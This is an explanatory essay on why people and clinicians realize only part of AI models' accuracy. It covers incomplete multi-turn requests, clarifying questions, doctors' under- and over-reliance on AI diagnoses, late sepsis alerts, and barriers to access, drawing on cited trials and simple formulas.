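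In failed *InteractiveWorld* tasks, 70% to 86% of first errors, depending on the model, came from the assistant misreading the scene or forgetting what had happened. If the assistant gives the wrong instruction, it makes little difference whether a human or a model carries it out. A simulated person is therefore a reasonable way to test whether an assistant's instructions are correct, but a poor way to test whether people know what to tell it.

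### Requests that arrive in pieces

Chatbots can give less accurate answers when a person supplies the facts over several messages, even if every fact is eventually included. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and programming tasks. They simulated conversations in which a model received the full request at once or in pieces over several turns. The models scored 39% lower on average when the request came in pieces. They guessed at missing details early, produced a full solution too soon, and then relied on it even when later messages showed that it was wrong. Their best performance fell only a little, and most of the loss came from much less consistent results from one attempt to the next.

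Doctors saw a similar weakness when they tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok on patient cases. According to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, the chatbots drew premature conclusions from limited information and were wrong 80% of the time, but they did well later in the cases, when they had more complete information.

Researchers disagree about the nature of this loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They recovered a significant part of the loss by placing a "mediator" between the user and the model, which uses records of past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, treat the loss as something to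 train away. In their method, a copy of the model that sees the whole request teaches a copy that sees it in pieces. Small models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their scores on complete requests. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even the leading models still had the problem.

The loss over several turns probably explains only a small part of the Oxford result. A chatbot went from a right answer to a mixture of right and wrong ones in two of the 30 transcripts, while 16 people left out facts in their first message and nine of them never added any. The loss may matter much more for longer tasks, such as writing a program. People can avoid some of it by starting a new conversation and giving all the facts in one message, if they know the facts by then.

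### Chatbots that ask questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. They ask. A chatbot could do the same, but it needs to choose its questions well, because people won't answer many of them. Decision theory has a standard way to define how much a question is worth:

```
value of a question = expected result of the best action after hearing the answer
                      − expected result of the best action now
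```

Asking the student at the cinema "Did the headache start suddenly?" is very useful because a yes should lead straight to emergency care. There is no use in asking which film they were watching, since the answer wouldn't change the advice.

The largest test with people who had real symptoms is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when a symptom started and what makes it worse. Two chose their own questions. Each chatbot ended with a list of up to five possible diagnoses, which the researchers counted as correct if it included the diagnosis that the person reported from a health professional.

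The four chatbots that interviewed the user were 27.57% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead, and each of the four was individually more accurate than it. The two with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the benefit seems to come more from asking questions at all than from asking a particular set.

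This is good evidence that questions repair the account that a chatbot receives, but three features of the study limit what it can show about the answers people end up with:

- It scored the chatbot's list and not the user's conclusion. A list of five diagnoses that includes the right one is similar to what the Oxford participants had in front of them when they chose badly.
- Only 1,228 people had a usable diagnosis to compare with. Some had already seen a professional before the conversation, and may have described their symptoms better as a result.
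- About 40,000 people enrolled, and roughly a third completed a conversation. If long interviews put off impatient people, the accuracy figures leave them out.

There was also no group without a chatbot, so the study can't measure realized value.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a small test in which eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. Many participants also wanted advice on treatment, which the early versions handled less well. The researchers later tested chatbots that answer immediately and ask questions alongside the answer.

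An experiment outside medicine measured the results people got. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about missing details. They hid details from the description of a photograph and rewarded the model for each one it recovered by questioning a simulated user. Then 76 people used the trained and untrained versions in 456 sessions. Each person looked at a photograph, described it, and answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. An image generator then produced a copy.

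With the trained version, people answered 2.81 questions per image instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images also matched the photographs better. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the questions improved the image by 0.016 with the trained version, nearly double the 0.0085 with the untrained one but still a small gain. People who answered no questions or only one saw no significant benefit, which suggests that the improvement came from the answers. The trained version's questions were longer, and people exchanged about 72 more words with it per image.

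The participants could see the photograph the whole time but still left out important details, as the Oxford participants did with their scenarios. The training also carried over from simulated users to real ones, which is encouraging given how poorly simulated patients predicted human results. It won't always carry over so well. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the choice of simulated user in training affects how well an assistant serves people, and recommends simulations based on real human behavior over models that only role-play users.

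### Does the Oxford result hold for newer models?

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with 2026 models. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance and leave open whether better models would help users or only widen the gap between how the model performs alone and how it performs with a person.

A few newer trials come close. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involves people preparing for a real appointment, but all three of its groups use a chatbot and differ only in the instructions the chatbot is given. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial in China, has the needed comparison. According to Veeva's listing, it randomly assigned members of the public to use either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common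 illnesses and choose care. It also compares them with their own first guesses, the model alone and doctors. Its results will be the most direct check on the Oxford finding.

*InteractiveWorld* offers some indirect evidence about 2026 models. Wang and colleagues turned each of their 120 tasks into a single question about a fixed series of images. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the Fable 5.2 that Epoch tested, answered about 62% of these questions correctly but guided a simulated person to the goal in only 42% of the interactive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58% on the questions and 31% on the interactive tasks. Part of this gap is unrelated to communication, since an interactive task requires many correct steps and a question requires only one. On everyday decisions, which often need only a single judgment, Fable 5.1 scored higher on the interactive tasks (85%) than on the questions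 (70%).

My best guess is that newer models lose less accuracy when people describe their problems badly, mainly if developers make the models ask clarifying questions.

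## Why do professionals reject good advice and accept bad advice?

The Oxford participants struggled to pick the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions, partly because they had no medical training. Doctors have that training, but in most trials they also score below the AI working alone. They reject advice that would have corrected them and sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one. How much each kind of mistake lowers their scores depends on how often it can occur.

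### The four cases

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, then sees an AI's answer and makes a final decision. If both are right or both are wrong, they have given the same answer, so the advice can change the result only when they disagree and either the AI or the person is right.

```
final accuracy = B + c·A + (1 − w)·H
```

*B* is the share of questions that both the human and the AI get right, *A* the share that only the AI gets right, and *H* the share that only the human gets right. The human accepts a share *c* of the AI's right advice after starting with a wrong answer, and a share *w* of its wrong advice after starting with the right answer. Under-reliance is a low *c*, and over-reliance is a high *w*.

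Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the person accepts half of the AI's valid corrections and follows 30% of its wrong advice.

| Case | Share of questions | Person ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63% | 63% |
| Only the AI right | 27% | 13.5% |
| Only the person right | 7% | 4.9% |
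| Both wrong | 3% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 81.4% |

The AI is 20 points more accurate than the person, and its advice closes 11.4 points of that gap. Refusing good corrections lowers the person's accuracy by 13.5 points, while following bad advice lowers it by 2.1, because an AI that is right 90% of the time offers many more good corrections than bad ones. To match the AI's accuracy, the person would have to accept about 82% of good corrections (*c* in 0.63 + 0.27*c* + 0.049 = 0.90). Even someone who never followed bad advice would have to accept 74%.

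The errors of people and AI probably overlap somewhat, since some questions are hard for both. If both were wrong on 6% of questions instead of 3%, the result would fall slightly, to 80.8%. The best possible result would fall more, from 97% to 94%.

A hospital could easily miss the problem. In this example, the person's final answer matches 85% of the AI's right answers, which looks like healthy trust, but the person would have got most of those questions right anyway. Records from real hospitals present the same difficulty. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% when it found none. They rejected 30% of the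 flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted almost all of them. These figures measure how often radiologists agreed with the AI, but not how often they should have or what they would have concluded without it. To measure *c* and *w*, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone.

### How radiologists combine the AI's reading with their own

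*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patient's X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's estimates with and without the AI. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

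According to Agarwal and colleagues' August 2026 revision, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Its predictions did move their estimates about 18% closer to its own. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made them slightly more accurate.

The explanation lies in how radiologists updated their estimates. Agarwal and colleagues described this with an equation for the odds of disease, meaning the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is not:

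```
log(final odds) = b × (log of the factor by which the AI's evidence multiplies the odds)
                + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)
```

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists gave their own reading close to its proper weight (*d* = 0.88) but gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of its proper weight (*b* = 0.26). If a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30% and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine, correct updating would raise the estimate to 79%. With the estimated weights, the estimate would rise only to 46%.

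Giving the AI too little weight can shrink the benefit without making a radiologist worse off, but the radiologists also made an error that can do harm. They treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had seen. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the abnormality because it is double the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as a new clue becomes more confident. But the AI's estimate from the same X-ray is lower than the radiologist's, which is normally a reason to become less confident.

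The results fit this account. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates when they should have lowered them, and became less accurate. When the AI gave a confident prediction that disease was absent, they became more accurate. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

Open distrust of the AI explains little of this. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found that people gave the AI too little weight. According to an article in Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more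 accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

The X-ray experiment used an AI from 2019 and measured accuracy by agreement with specialists, who can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other definitions of the right answer.

### Doctors who consult language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily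 be due to chance.

Every doctor in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the model, so low uptake can't explain the result. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 the full text of each case, while most of the doctors used such tools less than once a week. But the trial did not test this or any other explanation, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without it.

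Later trials found larger gains in diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a version of GPT-4 set up to work with the doctor on a diagnosis, answering either before or after the doctor did. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 60 doctors in Pakistan took 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognize its mistakes, and then a randomly chosen half got access to GPT-4o. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of GPT-5 with 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists.

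| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

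The trials used different cases and scoring, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Still, doctors in the newer trials realized about 50% to 70% of the AI's lead, while the doctors with GPT-4 in 2023 realized almost none.

The trial in Pakistan measured the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained doctors. The doctors without GPT-4o had taken the same course, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed to the large gain. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi teaches, describes such training as essential. The Pakistani doctors also had more to gain, because without the AI they scored far below the Americans, but that comparison is uncertain because the cases and graders differed.

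The kidney trial comes closest to measuring *c* directly. Doctors in the AI group first listed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their list. In 178 cases, the doctor's list was wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these, or 47.8%, close to the one half assumed in the example above. Those 85 corrections account for almost all of the group's improvement, from 25.4% before seeing the AI's suggestion to 57.5% after. Poor prompts can't explain the 93 missed corrections, because the doctors were shown the right diagnosis without having to write a prompt.

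Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, which may understate over-reliance. The 69 make up about a quarter of the group's answers, the same share that was right before anyone saw the AI, so they seem to include the many right answers with which GPT-5 agreed. The share of wrong advice that doctors followed should be based only on cases in which GPT-5 disagreed with a right answer. There are fewer of these, so the rate could be noticeably higher.

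The AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who never saw the AI, perhaps because the AI group put less effort into a first answer they knew they could change. The 20-point difference between the two groups is therefore a better guide to the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Over-reliance is hard to measure in ordinary trials because they contain few wrong suggestions, so some researchers have planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.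 These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%, and the gap was 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Not all of the difference is harm from bad advice. The comparison group had good advice on the cases where the other group had bad advice, so the difference combines the loss of useful help with the effect of being misled. If *h* is how often a doctor is right alone, the drop on each altered case is:

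```
drop = (1 − h)·c + h·w
```

With the rates from the example (*h* = 70%, *c* = 50%, *w* = 30%), a doctor would be right 85% of the time with good advice and 49% with bad advice. That is a drop of 36 points on each altered case. When half of the cases are altered, the overall drop is 18 points, almost exactly what the trial found. Of the 36 points, 15 come from not getting good advice and 21 from following bad advice. Other rates would fit the trial equally well, and only a third group with no AI could separate the two effects.

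Similarly, a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have made that error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients, sometimes with an AI listening in and suggesting diagnoses. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same error 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. This suggests that roughly 28% of the doctors who would not have made the error themselves adopted it from the AI. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so this is a rough estimate.

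*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effects. Wrong AI suggestions cut the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, depending on the radiologists' experience.

### What changes the two rates

Stated confidence has the most direct experimental support of the usual explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained to use AI judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating produced by three other AI models and a red, yellow or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cues helped. I would guess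 the rating for each case did, because a single benchmark score gives a doctor no way to tell good advice from bad.

A confidence rating helps only if it tracks accuracy and the user knows how to use it. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when the AI was unsure. Users' own confidence is also unreliable. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not match the AI's accuracy.

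The evidence that explanations protect people from bad advice is weak. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, their accuracy was 63.9%, not a significant improvement. An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive as well as easier to check, so its form probably matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected doctors' accuracy on image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

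Whether the doctor or the AI answers first may matter, but the trials have not shown that it does. In theory, a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may defend it, while one who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. When Everett and colleagues tested the order directly, doctors scored 3 points higher if the AI went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. That result is too uncertain to justify redesigning a clinic. If *c* is the larger problem, as in the example, the case for showing the advice early is stronger than the usual warnings about anchoring suggest.

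Time pressure is a plausible cause, but none of these trials varied it. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors give their opinion that the usual time pressures will probably make errors from over-reliance worse. In the hospital data on blood clots, radiologists' monthly workloads nearly doubled over the period in which they came to reject fewer of the AI's flags. They may have had less time to question the flags, or they may have learned that the AI was usually right.

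The effect of liability is also untested, since none of these experiments changed a doctor's legal risk. Agarwal and colleagues did test one habit that fear of lawsuits might produce, in which radiologists avoid ruling out a disease by reporting whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. They found that radiologists instead lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that disease was absent. The radiologists also knew that the patients were from old records, so nobody could sue them over these readings, yet they still underweighted the AI. Liability therefore isn't needed to explain under-reliance, though it could make it worse in a real hospital.

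### When keeping one's own judgment is worth the cost

When AI errors are common or dangerous, doctors have a good reason to risk rejecting some good advice in order to catch bad advice. According to LUMS, the doctors in the Pakistani training trial outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved "red flags" and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Red flags are signs of serious illness, so missing them is worse than an average mistake. The trials also tend to understate what doctors know, because doctors can learn things from a real patient that nobody has written down.

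Compared with leaving the decision to the AI, a person's judgment saves (1 − *w*)·*H* and loses (1 − *c*)·*A*. In the example, the person catches the AI's error on 4.9% of questions and refuses a right correction on 13.5%. The person's judgment therefore does more good than harm only if the errors it catches are, on average, at least 2.8 times as harmful as the errors it causes. That's plausible if the AI tends to miss emergencies and the correct advice the doctor refuses is mostly about minor conditions. If the AI were right 99% of the time and nothing else changed, the errors caught would have to be about 30 times as harmful.

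Accepting more advice of every kind raises *c* and *w* together. If a person can't tell good corrections from bad ones, always following the AI is the best policy whenever the AI is more accurate, and the person's review only takes up time. Judgment helps when the person can tell the two apart, as with a patient whose history the AI hasn't seen. Deferring to the AI can also do harm in the long run. Medical Economics lists "deskilling", the loss of ability from relying on AI, as one reason that doctor-AI pairs disappoint, and a doctor who can no longer spot the AI's errors can't protect patients from them.

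Another option is to divide the cases between professionals and the AI instead of sharing every one. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide whether an X-ray shows airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, because they do better than the AI when it is uncertain. They should decide most of those cases without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction correctly with their own judgment, they should see it in many more cases.

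Agarwal and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to generative AI. The division also requires a hospital to let an AI decide alone, but the AI tools that US regulators have approved for clinical decisions usually only support a doctor. In that role, the AI only has to improve on what the doctor would do without it. In the example, a person who follows 30% of wrong advice needs to accept only 8% of right corrections to break even.

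## What is lost when advice comes late or cannot be carried out?

People willing to follow correct advice still gain nothing from it if it comes too late or they cannot act on it. For example, a correction may reach a doctor after the patient has gone home, or a patient may be advised to see a specialist when none has a free appointment. In the formula for the realized gain, *e* · *u* · (*P* − *b*), late or unreachable advice lowers *u* and advice that people cannot carry out lowers *e*, however good the answers are.

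### Advice that comes too late

Advice can change a decision only while the decision is open. If it arrives after a delay *t*:

```
expected value = V(t) × (chance that the decision is still open at t)
```

*V(t)* is the benefit of getting the advice at time *t*, if the person can still act on it. This benefit often shrinks as *t* grows, because many treatments do less good when they start later.

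Suppose a fast AI answers within a minute and is right 80% of the time, while a slow one takes half an hour and is right 95% of the time. In an emergency department where 95% of decisions are still open after a minute and 60% after half an hour, the fast AI gives a right answer in time 76% of the time and the slow one 57%. The slow AI is better for someone with a month left to file a tax return. A benchmark with no time limit ranks the slow AI higher in both cases.

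Advice can also come too late because the person has already worked out the answer, as often happened with a well-known AI for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, offers the model, which estimates each patient's risk so that staff can treat sepsis sooner.

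*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked the model's predictions in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of those stays. The model scored each patient every 20 minutes, and the hospital sent an alert when the score reached a set threshold.

Kamran and colleagues wanted to know how many of the good predictions came before doctors suspected sepsis. They couldn't observe suspicion, so they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (a check for signs of poor blood flow) as a sign of it. In 85% of hospital stays with sepsis, doctors ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria.

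The table shows how the results change depending on which predictions are counted. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
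| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model eventually flagged 79% of the patients with sepsis, but it flagged only 20% before their doctors had begun to act. So about three-quarters of its correct alerts came when doctors already suspected sepsis.

One reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which raised a patient's score after a doctor had become suspicious. Another is that hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop shows the effect of having less information, that effect accounts for more than half of Epic's drop.

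The last row may be too strict a test, because an alert that arrives after a lactate test could still lead a doctor to start antibiotics sooner. But when Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction made before the first order of antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was only 0.55. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patients. Such benefits are possible, since an alert can prompt a nurse to check a patient whom the doctor has not seen for hours.

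Suppose a model sends 100 correct alerts, 70 of them after treatment has started. Each of the other 30 could bring treatment forward by three hours, but doctors act on only 20, so patients get treatment 60 hours sooner in total. Someone who counted all 100 alerts as useful would have expected 300 hours. Of the missing 240 hours, 210 are lost to late alerts and 30 to ignored ones. If only 5% of the alerts sent before treatment are correct, the 30 useful ones arrive among 570 false alarms, which gives doctors good reason to ignore some alerts.

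Later studies of the same version found similar delays. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and reports that the median alert gave doctors zero minutes of warning.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems, along with many false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most evaluators do, but 0.62 when they evaluated every prediction separately. The lower figure is closer to what a doctor experiences, because a doctor who looks at a score at noon doesn't know whether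 it will be the highest of the stay.

The second version may also target the wrong moment, because Epic trained it to predict when a patient meets Sepsis-3, a formal definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition. An alert four hours before that point would therefore come three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians may notice sepsis sooner in a case description than on a busy ward, so the real difference is probably smaller.

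### When a faster reading brings faster care

Two randomized trials tested AI that speeds up the reading of medical images. Patients got faster treatment in one and not in the other.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot with a tube, usually passed up from the groin, but the patient's chances of a good recovery fall with every delay. The AI checks the scan for a blocked artery and sends an alert to the stroke team's phones, on average within five minutes. The team can also use the app to view the scan and message each other.

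Four hospitals in the Houston area switched the system on one after another, three of them in random order. Among 243 patients, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes before the switch to 88 after it. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (margin of error 4.2 to 18.2).

The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the messaging. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that the app let teams prepare at the same time instead of one after another, and that staff may also have moved faster because colleagues could see the alerts. Almost all the time saved was between the scan and the procedure, where both the alert and the messages would help. More patients could live independently after 90 days with the app (42% against 32%), but that difference could be due to chance.

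The second trial, LungIMPACT, tested AI on chest X-rays that family doctors in England had requested (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). The AI marked every X-ray for the person who would report on it. On randomly chosen days, it also moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Because both groups had the AI's opinion, the trial measured the value of a faster reading.

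In a study of 93,326 X-rays from five hospital trusts, the median report came after 34.1 hours on days when the AI reordered the queue and 47.0 hours on other days, but patients waited just as long for everything that followed.

| | Stroke alerts (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues) | Chest X-rays (Woznitza and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI sped up | Spotting the blocked artery and telling the team | The report on the X-ray |
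| Median wait for the result that matters, without the faster reading | 100 minutes to the procedure | 46 days to a lung cancer diagnosis |
| Median wait with it | 88 minutes | 44 days, a difference that could be due to chance |
| Next step | A stroke team already on duty | A CT scan, often with a long wait |

The report took about two of the 46 days, so even an instant report would have shortened the wait by only about 4%. The actual saving was 13 hours, or about 1%. In the stroke trial, by contrast, 85 of the 100 minutes came after the scan began, and the team could use each minute it saved.

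An earlier British trial by members of the same team makes the chest X-ray result more surprising. A radiographer (a specialist who takes X-rays and can also report on them) read the X-ray at once and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 people with lung cancer, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the two days that a faster report could save. Most of the gain must have come from skipping the wait between the report and the scan. In LungIMPACT, a patient had gone home by the time the report arrived, whether it took 34 hours or 47. Only 172 patients in the whole trial got a CT scan on the day of their X-ray.

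A faster reading therefore speeds up care if someone is ready to act on it, or if it arrives before the patient leaves. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals could have a person immediately review every X-ray the AI flags and, if the person agrees, start the follow-up tests. They did not test this, and they suspect hospitals lack the capacity to report immediately and arrange the follow-up tests quickly. Family doctors' patients in England waited a median of 15 days for a chest CT in April 2025, while the national guideline for a suspicious X-ray is 72 hours.

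The trial also points to a longer delay that reordering the queue could not shorten. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the AI had flagged the X-ray but the human report was normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the report found something. Some of the normal reports were probably reasonable, since the AI also flagged thousands of X-rays that showed nothing. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few clear errors in the human reports.

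### People who cannot get the advice

People who can't reach the AI often differ from those who can, so an average gain may hide a larger loss among the people who need help most.

Google's AI for diabetic eye disease, which reads photographs of the retina, had matched specialists on stored images. In 2020 a Google team led by Emma Beede described how nurses used it in clinics in Thailand. The nurses often couldn't make the room dark enough for good photographs, and the AI didn't grade images below its quality standard. Patients whose images were rejected might then have to travel to a specialist on another day. The nurses also had to upload each image over the internet, so a slow connection made patients wait longer.

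Refusing to grade a poor image is a sensible safeguard, because a guess could miss a disease that leads to blindness. But a test that uses only good images doesn't count the patients who get no answer. If an AI is right on 95% of the images it grades and rejects one in five, it gives 76% of patients a right answer. Patients whose images are rejected may also be sicker than average, since a cataract can blur a photograph of the retina.

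Price matters even when the AI works well. In 2021 the US Medicare program began paying hospitals extra for using AI to detect blocked arteries, which made the AI easier to afford. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish evaluation of a different chest X-ray AI, in which costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray, although the hospital had made other changes at the same time. At that rate, the roughly 2.2 million chest X-rays that English family doctors request each year would cost about £8 million more.

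Installing an AI takes work too. Before the Houston hospitals could use the stroke alerts, they had to pass a security review and change how their scanners sent images. Staff had to install the app, and the vendor spent two days training people at each hospital. The number of active users then rose sharply at all four hospitals and stayed high, probably because the hospitals had done this work in advance and because the alerts came to people's phones, so nobody had to remember to ask.

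Few groups have adopted AI as widely as scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46.6% used AI intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. Participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. If these figures are roughly right, better access alone would add little to what such scientists gain from AI.

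### Advice that people cannot carry out

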